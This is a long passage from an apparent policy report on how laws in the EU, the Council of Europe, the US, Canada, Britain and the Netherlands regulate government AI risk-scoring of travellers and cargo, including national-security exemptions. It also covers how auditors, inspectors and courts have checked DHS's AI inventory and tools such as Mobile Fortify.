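Laws on government AI usually require testing, human review and a chance to appeal, but exempt national security from some or all of these duties. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, call France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 arguably the international gold standard. The act requires public bodies to tell people when a decision about them is automated, release the algorithm on request and offer an appeal to a human reviewer. But French law lifts the duty to notify where disclosure would harm national defence or state security, the grounds a security agency is most likely to cite.

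Nearly all such rules concern decisions about individuals, so few of them apply to scenario scoring. A government could let a language model score the likelihood of a pandemic in its risk register without triggering most of them, because the register holds no personal data and isn't used to decide anyone's case. The American rules might apply if officials relied mainly on the score for a decision with a significant effect on public health, such as how many ventilators to buy.

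### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for the "high-risk" uses listed in its Annex III. One entry, which describes traveller scoring almost exactly, covers AI that authorities use to assess a risk, including a security risk, posed by a person who intends to enter or has entered a member state. Other entries cover tools that help officials examine visa and asylum applications, and some police tools for profiling people or judging how likely they are to offend. A supplier can normally argue that a listed tool is not high-risk because it does only a minor preparatory task, but not if the tool profiles people, as traveller scoring does.

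The border entry covers risks that people pose, so it probably doesn't cover a tool that scores containers. An importer whose goods sit in a port for a week because of a bad score therefore gets much less protection from the Act than a passenger whom officers question for an hour.

The table compares a border force that scores travellers with an intelligence service that runs the same software purely for national security.

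| Duty under the AI Act | Border force | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier manages risks, checks the training data, tests accuracy and documents the tool | Yes | Only if the supplier also offers the tool for a covered use |
| Trained staff oversee the tool and can override it | Yes | No |
| User keeps the tool's logs for at least six months | Yes | No |
| User assesses the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Yes | No |
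| Supplier and user register the tool in an EU database | Yes, in a section closed to the public | No |
| User explains the tool's role in a decision that seriously affects someone | Yes, unless another law restricts it | No |
| Nobody predicts a person's crimes from profiling or personality alone | Yes | No |

The right-hand column follows from Article 2(3). According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private companies as well as public bodies.

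The Act exempts a tool only if it is exclusively for national security. If a company sells one traveller-scoring program to both a border force and an intelligence service, it has to test and document the program because the border force's purpose is not exempt. The intelligence service has no duties of its own but benefits from the company's tests. If the company instead built a separate version only for the intelligence service, nobody would have to test that version under the Act. If the service later lent that version to the border force for routine checks, the Act would then cover it.

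National security is hard to separate from public security when the police and an intelligence service are looking for the same terrorist. EU law generally treats the police search as public security, which the AI Act covers, while the intelligence service would call its own search national security, which the Act excludes. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on Verfassungsblog, argues that this difficulty may limit the exception in practice, and that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain ordered telecoms companies to hand data to its intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security. A future ruling could narrow the AI Act's exception in the same way, particularly for private suppliers.

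Most of the border force's duties have not started. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier. National Law Review reported that it moved the date for stand-alone Annex III tools to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products. A program that scores bookings on an ordinary server is a stand-alone tool, so the 2027 date applies to it.

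The Act as adopted in 2024 gives some border systems even longer. AI components of the EU's large border databases, including the travel-authorisation system ETIAS, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in service before August 2027. If ETIAS launches in spring 2027, any AI in it could run for more than three years before the high-risk duties apply.

Meanwhile, rules already in force give travellers some protection. The ban on predicting crime from profiling or personality alone has applied since February 2025. EU data-protection law for the police generally forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone, unless a law authorises them and provides for human intervention. The Court's 2022 limits on self-learning systems come from the passenger-records directive, so the Omnibus does not postpone them. Intelligence services must still respect their national constitutions and the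 European Convention on Human Rights. The human-rights court in Strasbourg has required independent authorisation and review of bulk interception under the Convention, but it has set no comparable duties for risk scores.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have signed it. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. It commits governments to assess AI's risks to human rights, document systems that significantly affect those rights, and give people enough information to challenge decisions.

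Article 3 lets a government exempt AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" from the treaty, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. This condition mostly restates obligations that these governments already had, and the article does not require them to show that they are meeting it. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

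The treaty's national-security exemption is also broader than the AI Act's. A border tool that looks for both smugglers and terrorists is not *exclusively* for national security, so the AI Act applies to it. But a government could plausibly argue that the same tool is *related to* national security and decline to apply the treaty. This would make little difference in an EU country, where the Act would still apply, but in a country with no AI law of its own, the treaty might have been the only source of AI-specific duties.

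### High-impact uses in the United States

American rules on federal AI come mainly from the White House. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set most of them as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies. His memorandum, known as M-25-21, contains the full test for the "high-impact" uses that DHS and its critics disagree about. The AI's output must be a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

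- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as law-enforcement risk assessments of individuals and risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country, including for travel approval. A tool that scores foreign visitors fits the second description well. Cargo scoring may fit a third listed use, the enforcement of controls on shipping. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. A use can be high-impact even if a person reviews the output,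 but an agency can still deny, as DHS has, that the output was a principal basis for the decision.

Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must run tests that reflect the results expected in real use. If the supplier keeps the code secret, staff can run test cases through the tool and study its outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. An employee who had no part in developing the tool reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.

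Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must give users and the public a way to comment "where appropriate". It must also give people harmed by an AI-enabled decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The second qualification matters at a border, where an agency may well think it inappropriate to tell a suspected smuggler anything.

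The previous administration's version also required agencies to notify people harmed by a decision, let them opt out of AI-enabled decisions, and assess the AI's effect on equity, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025). Under M-25-21, an impact assessment should still describe any plans for dealing with unlawful discrimination. Losing notice is probably more serious for travellers, because someone who doesn't know that software picked her out has no reason to appeal against it.

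Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices and had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular tool if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must recheck each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. A border agency could interpret the second ground broadly, since it regards most of its work as critical.

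M-25-21 directs agencies but creates no rights for the public. A traveller can't sue an agency merely for skipping the impact assessment, though she might have a claim under the Constitution or another law.

The safeguards also depend on what counts as AI. M-25-21 excludes systems defined entirely by human-written rules, and the AI Act has a similar limit. The earlier customs points list, whose weights a person chose, is therefore not AI under either. If a program had learned the same points from past inspections, the list would count as AI in the United States, because the memorandum excludes no system for being too simple. An importer would get the same score from either list, but only the learned one could bring the safeguards. An agency that wanted to avoid the paperwork could have its analysts copy the learned weights into a rule they wrote themselves, though OMB might well object.

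### Where the American rules stop

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. US law defines these systems by what they do, such as supporting intelligence work, commanding military forces or holding classified information. Civilian agencies also own or operate some of them, as the White House's cybersecurity fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) mentions. M-25-21 also exempts the intelligence agencies from its practices for high-impact AI, although it encourages them to follow those practices.

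The same traveller-scoring software can therefore come under different rules within one department, even if it scores the same person and officers stop her at the same desk. The high-impact practices apply when the software runs on an ordinary border-agency computer. They are optional in the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, which belongs to the intelligence community. M-25-21 no longer applies if the border agency moves the software to a classified network.

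For a time, separate rules covered much of this gap. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and an accompanying framework for AI in national security systems. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, and letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. Its list of high-impact uses included classifying somebody as a suspected terrorist when that could affect their liberty or ability to enter the country. Those uses required risk assessment, testing, trained operators and monitoring, much as high-impact civilian uses did.

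None of this is in force now. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. It ordered OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets government-wide security rules for these systems, to issue a new policy within 90 days. The policy is supposed to be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate, so it could restore something like the old practices. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no policy seems to have been made public. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which may contain rules that the public will not see.

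Until a new policy appears, the order provides mostly principles. AI in national security must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must not use it for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for meeting these obligations. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already illegal. Existing statutes, constitutional rights and agencies' own policies still apply, but the order has no equivalent of the old list of uses that needed extra checks.

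EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises this loss of concrete steps. EPIC also objects that the order repeatedly refers to the privacy and liberties of American *citizens*, although the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the country. That wording is especially worrying in border screening, where many of the people agencies score are foreigners.

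In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz see more merit in the order. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change, because both presidents' memoranda kept humans responsible for what AI does. But he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry the policy out. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should write the limits into law. The history of the 2024 framework supports him, since one president created it by memorandum and the next abolished it the same way less than 20 months later.

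The Department of Homeland Security has its own directive covering AI in its intelligence offices and national security systems. It bars improper large-scale monitoring of people and improper predictions of their future behaviour. But a September 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a ban, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy, MeriTalk reported. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objects that these waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil-rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

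The condition about government-wide policy limits waivers for ordinary border tools because M-25-21 still applies to them. M-25-21 does not cover classified tools, so a waiver for one might remove the most specific AI rule that still applied to it.

### Canada's score for scoring tools

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies to systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before using one, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Answers about the decision, the data and the people affected produce a raw impact score, and answers about precautions produce a mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department takes 15% off the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the safeguards the department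 must apply.

| Result | Impact level | Who makes the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | The system may |
| 26–50% | II | The system may |
| 51–75% | III | A person must |
| 76–100% | IV | A person must |

Suppose a tool for screening visitors has a raw score of 55%. With a mitigation score of 79% it stays at level III, but at 80% the tool's final score falls to about 47%, which is level II, and the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. One more precaution, perhaps a consultation or an extra data check, could remove that requirement. Risk matrices have the same weakness at their boundaries, but the questionnaire's questions, points and thresholds are public, so anybody can see the problem and complain about it.

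Sanders and Schneier praise the directive because it requires departments to explain risks and benefits in detail and consult certain stakeholders from the start. They would add a public comment period and a duty to respond to the comments.

The directive suits a border agency better than an intelligence service because it covers administrative decisions. Refusing somebody entry or a visa is an administrative decision, but monitoring a suspected spy usually isn't. Early versions of the directive also seem to have exempted national security systems outright. The directive is harder to apply when an intelligence service scores thousands of travellers and sends the border agency only a list of names. The border officer's decision is administrative, and the score plainly contributed to it, but the border agency may know too little about the tool to answer the questionnaire.

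### Britain's intelligence services

Britain has no general AI law. The main legal limits on scoring come from data-protection and surveillance law. Central government departments must also publish records of some algorithmic tools, but this requirement does not cover the intelligence agencies, and other bodies can withhold a record on security grounds.

Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies to MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and on paper its protections are generous. It generally forbids an agency from relying solely on automated processing to make a decision that significantly affects someone, unless the law authorises the decision or another exception applies. If an agency applies the results of its data processing to a person, that person can also ask for the reasoning behind the processing.

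Section 110 allows an agency to set aside most of the data-protection principles and all of these individual rights where national security requires it, though the agency still needs a lawful basis for using the data. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that the exemption is necessary. Anyone directly affected by the certificate can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash it if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it. But most people would never learn that an agency had scored them or that it had relied on a certificate.

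Police and border officers normally work under other parts of data-protection law, which also have national-security exemptions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the police may now take a significant automated decision without telling the person if national security or certain other reasons require it, provided that a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Officers could therefore act on a score and have somebody check it afterwards. The Act also allows a minister to place joint work by the police and an intelligence service under the intelligence rules, so a police tool can come under different rules without any change to its software.

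The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 covers an earlier stage, when the agencies obtain and search the data. Some of this data comes in "bulk personal datasets", such as lists of airline passengers, which are mostly about people of no intelligence interest. To keep and examine such a dataset, an agency generally needs a warrant issued by a minister and approved by an independent judicial commissioner. Both must consider whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. Amendments in 2024 created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as public social-media posts, partly because the agencies wanted to train AI on such material.

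This is stronger protection than most border systems offer, because someone with judicial experience must approve the agency's use of the data beforehand. But that approval does not check the score itself. When a commissioner approves a warrant for passenger data, they decide whether the agency may search it for terrorists. They need not find out how many innocent passengers the search tool will flag or whether it treats cash payments as suspicious.

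### Are the exemptions justified?

A published impact assessment could help foreign spies evade a risk-scoring tool, and telling a suspect that software has flagged him could ruin an investigation. These are good reasons to exempt an agency from publishing assessments and notifying suspects, but not from testing the tool. The AI Act shows how a law can allow secrecy without dropping other duties, since it requires border and police tools to be registered but keeps their entries out of public view.

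Speed is another reason. An agency that learns on Monday of an attack planned for Friday can't spend six months on an impact assessment. A temporary waiver with a later review would be enough for that emergency. But the operators of a system that scores every traveller for ten years can usually find time to test it before they switch it on.

The American administration also argues, in NSPM-11, that earlier "undue bureaucracy" slowed adoption while competitors deployed AI with little regard for oversight or civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. If an enemy can find a weakness in a network in minutes, a defender who waits a year for approval will lose. But the order does not estimate how much delay the 2024 safeguards caused. It also directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies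 to produce standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, so the administration evidently does not see testing itself as the obstacle. The disagreement seems to be about the rest of the 2024 framework, such as its list of banned uses.

The EU law excludes national security partly because the EU's treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* shows that the legislators relied on the same treaty article when they excluded military uses. Each national parliament remains free to impose equivalent duties on its own intelligence service.

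Critics answer that the exemptions remove safeguards where people most need them. Someone wrongly scored as a terrorism suspect may be unable to travel and never learn why, whereas a wrongly scored loan applicant is at least told of the refusal and can complain. *Cop out*, by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, warns that AI may make existing discrimination by police and immigration authorities look technically objective. An exemption can hide that discrimination even from officials who would want to correct it.

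Exemptions also give agencies a reason to relabel or move their tools. A border force may avoid legal duties by labelling its tool as national security, transferring it to an intelligence partner or running it on a classified network. There seems to be no public proof that an agency has moved a scoring tool for this purpose, but such proof is hard to obtain when systems are classified. The incentive would be weaker if exemptions depended on the harm disclosure would cause rather than on which agency uses the tool or which network it runs on.

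National-security agencies that are exempt from AI law must still follow other laws, such as British warrant requirements, as supporters of the exemption fairly point out. But surveillance laws mainly control which data an agency may obtain and search, and a scoring tool can do harm with data the agency holds lawfully. The 2024 US framework applied testing, assessment and bans to how AI tools use data inside classified systems. Because the US government wrote these duties for its own national-security agencies, it is hard to argue that they are incompatible with secrecy.

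## Who checks these tools, and what have they found?

Someone usually has the authority to examine an agency's scoring tools, even when the tools are exempt from testing. Reviewers include judges, university researchers and the agency's own privacy officers, and their access varies greatly.

| Checker | What they can usually see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Officers inside the agency | The tool, its data and its test results | Refuse approval, unless a superior overrules them |
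| Inspectors general and auditors | Most documents and staff, sometimes the tool | Publish findings and recommend changes |
| Specialist intelligence reviewers | Classified files and systems | Report to ministers or parliament, and in some countries order changes |
| Parliamentary committees | Whatever the agency hands over, including secrets in some countries | Question officials, change the law, cut budgets |
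| Courts | The evidence in one dispute | Order the agency to stop or to pay damages |
| Outside researchers | Published records and leaks | Publish criticism |

The reviewers with the most access to these tools tend to be the least independent. A privacy officer can readily test a tool but works for the people who want to use it. Intelligence reviewers probably come closest to having both access and independence.

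Those who check these tools have mostly published findings about records, such as whether an agency listed a tool or finished a review. Very few have published how often a named tool's scores were wrong.

### The American inventory

The fullest public record is the AI inventory of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Federal law requires agencies to list their AI uses and publish the list where practicable. Each entry gives a tool's purpose and stage of use. An independent website reproduces the inventory with a *Glossary* of its fields, which include independent review, monitoring after deployment, fail-safes and appeals.

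Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses in the January 2026 edition of DHS's AI inventory. Law enforcement accounted for 86 of them (36%), and DHS classed 35 of those 86 as high-impact. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran all but eight of the 86.

DHS's list of AI uses has grown quickly. The department listed 67 uses in 2023, and Just Security counted 158 active ones in the next edition. FedScoop's figures for January 2026 add up to 205. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, because the department's inspector general found that DHS had earlier left 66 uses out of its public reports, including ICE's facial-recognition system.

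Outsiders can't tell how much is still missing from DHS's list. According to DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), the list covers only unclassified and non-sensitive uses, so DHS could properly leave out a tool that scores terrorism suspects. Other agencies' public lists can leave out many uses. The FBI's senior AI official said the bureau had 139 approved uses, which FedScoop reported was more than double the number on its public list.

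DHS also missed the 3 April 2026 deadline for putting safeguards on its high-impact tools, and didn't publish its update on those safeguards until July. It had 51 active high-impact uses in January. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had by April filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others, so the size of the job doesn't explain DHS's delay.

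Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened between April and July to the tools with unfinished safeguards. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment, so it is unclear whether officials switched off any of the tools.

### What changed in July

According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the July update listed more than 50 high-impact uses and changed how DHS classified several tools. CBP moved its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool from "high-impact" to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and erased the risk information it had entered. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this possibly the most troubling entry in the set, because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence.

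CBP may have had a good reason. For example, if the tool only lets travellers confirm who they are, officers might not base any significant decision on its output. DHS may have the written explanation that federal policy requires, but the public can't judge a reason it hasn't seen. The erased fields would have helped people decide whether the first classification was right.

DHS did explain its downgrade of another tool, the Consular Consolidated Database. Immigration officers use the database, which includes facial recognition, to look for fraud in visa applications. The department described it as an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. But as with the surveillance towers, an officer may never look closely at an application unless the search finds something.

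The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, instead raised the rating of one tool, its "Answer Engine", to high-impact and described how it manages the risks. Bowman said this made the inventory more honest. But the entry lists an appeal process as "not applicable", and he objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or kept off a flight.

A tool's entry can also lose information when its listed stage changes. ICE moved its licence-plate tool back to "pilot", a category with lighter requirements, and removed the safeguard fields from its entry, which had all read "in-progress". DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. The update also revealed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, about a year before the public list showed it as deployed.

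ICE retired the Hurricane Score, a one-to-five rating of a person's risk of absconding that it had used since February 2019. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. DHS seems never to have published how often people with high scores absconded, so outsiders cannot check her guess or learn much from the score's seven years of use.

The share of tools that an agency calls high-impact is also hard to interpret. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports shares of 23% for DHS, 36% for the Justice Department and 59% for Veterans Affairs. Veterans Affairs runs a hospital system and DHS polices the border, so DHS's lower share doesn't prove that it classifies too few tools as high-impact. However, each agency classifies its own tools, and has less work to do if it gives them a lower classification.

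### A complete form with little in it

The most favourable official finding came in February 2026 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found the required information in DHS's January AI inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, accused DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they also argued that the public could not use the inventory to assess the risks and effects of particular systems.

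Both findings can be true because the GAO checked whether DHS had supplied the required information, while the critics asked whether that information was useful. One example is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE agents use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. The app identifies people rather than scoring their risk, but an agent can act on a wrong match just as an airport officer can act on a wrong flag. Its inventory entry, which the independent website reproduces under the title *Mobile Fortify*, lists faster identification among the benefits but gives no error rate.

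In January, the entry for ICE's use of the app stated that the agency had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plan and had no fail-safe or appeal process. Agents had been using the app since May 2025. An auditor checking for missing information would find nothing wrong with the entry, even though the safeguards were not yet in place.

In the revised edition, which EconoTimes dates to 12 June, the answer on monitoring was "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." That is an improvement if it is accurate, but the entry still doesn't include how many people agents scanned, how many of the matches were wrong, or what the monitoring found. It adds that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP runs, so a person stopped by ICE agents would have to ask CBP for the error rate.

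The GAO's check also came five months before the July update, so it could not cover the information that CBP and ICE removed. DHS had met a narrow standard that it had previously failed. In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), the GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 federal inventories. It still found gaps in the next version that DHS submitted, in March 2024.

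### The department's account

DHS gave its fullest defense of its checks with the 2024 inventory. Eric Hysen, then its chief AI officer, wrote that he had reviewed and approved each use case against the required practices, which included tests in realistic conditions, human oversight and continuing checks for discrimination. FedScoop reported that he had not needed to waive any requirement, although the White House budget office had given five tools more time.

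DHS has been less forthcoming about Mobile Fortify. It told the Washington Post that the app had "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on who could use the data and how long the government kept it. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* contrasts this with an internal document, obtained by 404 Media, according to which people can't refuse a scan and the government keeps the images for 15 years. DHS had earlier declined to "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods" in a statement recorded by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

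ICE also relies on internal checks for a $125 million contract it awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September 2026. The contract covers monitoring a million people and identifying possible crime and fraud before it happens. A spokesperson told FedScoop that ICE's information office would assess any AI the contractor used against the department's AI directive. That office could in principle examine the model and its errors, but it is part of the agency that bought the service, and ICE did not promise to publish its assessment.

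### What auditors have found

Two years before its favourable finding, the GAO looked more closely at the only two cybersecurity uses in the DHS inventory. *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that, according to officials, one of them was not AI. DHS reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether each tool was AI.

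Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) identified the mislabelled tool as Automated Scoring and Feedback, which models cyber threats. Because this tool turned out not to be AI, the GAO assessed only the other one against its AI standards.

Another audit found a similar gap caused by the definition of AI. Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance* reports that DHS was writing policies to assess AI for bias but had no plans to write them for its other detection and monitoring technologies, because no rule required it to.

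The remaining cybersecurity tool looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats, so that staff don't share it unnecessarily. The GAO judged the tool against 11 practices and found that DHS had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. DHS had not adopted the other two, which were documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable.

The auditors worked from documents and interviews and do not appear to have run the tool, but DHS accepted all eight of their recommendations and had carried them out by January 2025. Its staff now track the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time each detection takes, on a dashboard that analysts check every month. This is one of the few cases in which an outside check led a security agency to measure a tool's errors, although DHS does not seem to publish the figures. Requiring an agency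 to measure errors would be more valuable for a tool that scores travellers.

The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with separate legal authority, published a wider audit on 30 January 2025. The audit contains 20 recommendations, according to AILA's *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the inspector general also gave the department credit for appointing a chief AI officer and listing its tools.

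The criticisms concerned the offices that oversee DHS's use of AI. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the privacy office had no formal way to decide which programmes to review first or to confirm that staff had finished a review. In 2024, the office found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The office for civil rights had drafted a method for assessing AI's risks but had not finished it. Both offices were short of resources.

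The inspector general also found limited evidence for the department's claim that its AI met federal requirements, because there was no formal process for validating what its agencies reported. This finding is in tension with Hysen's statement a few weeks earlier that he had checked each use himself. He may well have done so, but without records that others can inspect, his approval is of little use to an auditor, especially after he leaves.

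Some audits of AI in security work don't look for harm. A 2022 law requires the inspectors general of American intelligence agencies to audit how their agencies are carrying out a set of AI requirements. The main criticism in the Energy Department inspector general's audit, *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), was that the department needed to make more progress in bringing AI into its intelligence work. An agency could pass such an audit without knowing anything about its tools' false positives.

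Auditors can't force an agency to act on what they find. In 2026, the GAO counted 507 open recommendations to DHS on all subjects. In May 2025, it had listed 39 recommendations to DHS as priorities. By the 2026 count, DHS had carried out five of those, and the GAO had dropped two and added seven, so the total was still 39.

### Watchdogs without members or staff

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the American body best placed to examine a classified scoring tool. Congress created it to review counterterrorism programmes, and its members and staff can read classified files. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three to make formal decisions.

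Two of them sued. A district judge ruled in their favour in May 2025, but the government appealed, and the case was still before the appeals court in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports their lawyer's argument that Congress showed it wanted the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a key clause from its statute. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) argues that the court should protect the board and points out that the outcome could affect other agencies too.

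The board's staff have kept working, and in April 2026 they issued a long report on Section 702, the law under which American agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), from the Volokh Conspiracy, summarises it approvingly. The staff found that FBI searches for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5% followed the latest rules. They also examined the use of Section 702 data to vet people who want to enter the United States, and questioned whether the agencies were doing as much of this vetting as Congress had intended.

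Reviewers with access to secrets can therefore publish useful numbers without exposing sources. But the 98.5% measures whether agents followed the rules when they searched, and a search that follows every rule can still point to the wrong person. Nothing comparable exists on the accuracy of a scoring tool, and the board does not appear to have regained its quorum.

The civil-rights office at DHS is in worse condition. In March 2025 the department cut nearly all of the office's roughly 150 staff and accused the office of obstructing immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, DHS said it would continue the office's legally required duties. There is no public sign that the office has finished the method for assessing AI that the inspector general asked for two months before the cuts.

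DHS still has a privacy office, but its task is narrower. Under the AI directive that DHS revised in September 2026, the chief privacy officer must ensure that AI complies with privacy protections, but no longer that it "does not erode" them. A tool that meets every existing rule but lets officers profile ten times as many people would raise a question under the old wording, but might not under the new wording.

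Inspectors general also have less job security now. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but declined to reinstate those who sued. The DHS inspector general kept his post, but a president could easily remove him or his successors.

### Lawmakers and judges

Legislators can compel answers only if enough of them agree to. In September 2025 a group of Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify and to explain its policies by 2 October. In a follow-up letter published by Senator Markey's office, they complained that ICE had not responded. Senators in the minority can't normally issue a subpoena on their own, so an agency can ignore them with little consequence. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, by contrast, has routine access to secret material,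 though ministers can withhold some of it.

A court can demand evidence that a senator can't get. Illinois and Chicago sued over immigration enforcement in January 2026, and their complaint covers ICE's use of Mobile Fortify. If the case gets far enough, the judge could order the government to produce records of how agents used the app. The government can resist by arguing that disclosure would harm national security, and judges often accept that argument.

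A Dutch case shows that a government can also lose in court by withholding too much from the judges. The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to combine official records and flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because it feared people would adapt their behaviour. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the judges could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. They did not need to find a wrong score to reach that ruling. SyRI was a welfare tool, however, and a court might give an intelligence service more latitude.

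### Britain

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees how Britain's intelligence agencies and police use surveillance powers. His inspectors can require documents, explanations and access to the agencies' computer systems, and a Technology Advisory Panel of scientists helps him understand what they find. In principle, the inspectors could examine a model, its training data and its test results.

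The panel's best-known work on AI is guidance with questions to help officials decide whether using AI on private data is proportionate, including how much of the data processed by the machine a person will see. No published inspection seems to include the error rate of a named scoring tool or a statement that inspectors tested one.

Inspectors with strong powers can miss a problem, as an older case at MI5 shows. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about British surveillance ruled that MI5 had held some data unlawfully since late 2014, because it lacked proper safeguards for keeping and deleting the data. Inspectors had visited MI5 during those years but learned how serious the problem was only in 2019, when MI5 reported it. A faulty setting in a scoring model would probably be harder to spot than data that MI5 should have deleted, particularly if inspectors check by reading the paperwork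 for a sample of warrants.

### The Netherlands

Dutch law is unusual in explicitly making the heads of the two intelligence services responsible for the quality of their data processing, including the algorithms and models they use. The review committee (CTIVD) checks whether they meet this duty and can access the services' systems to do so.

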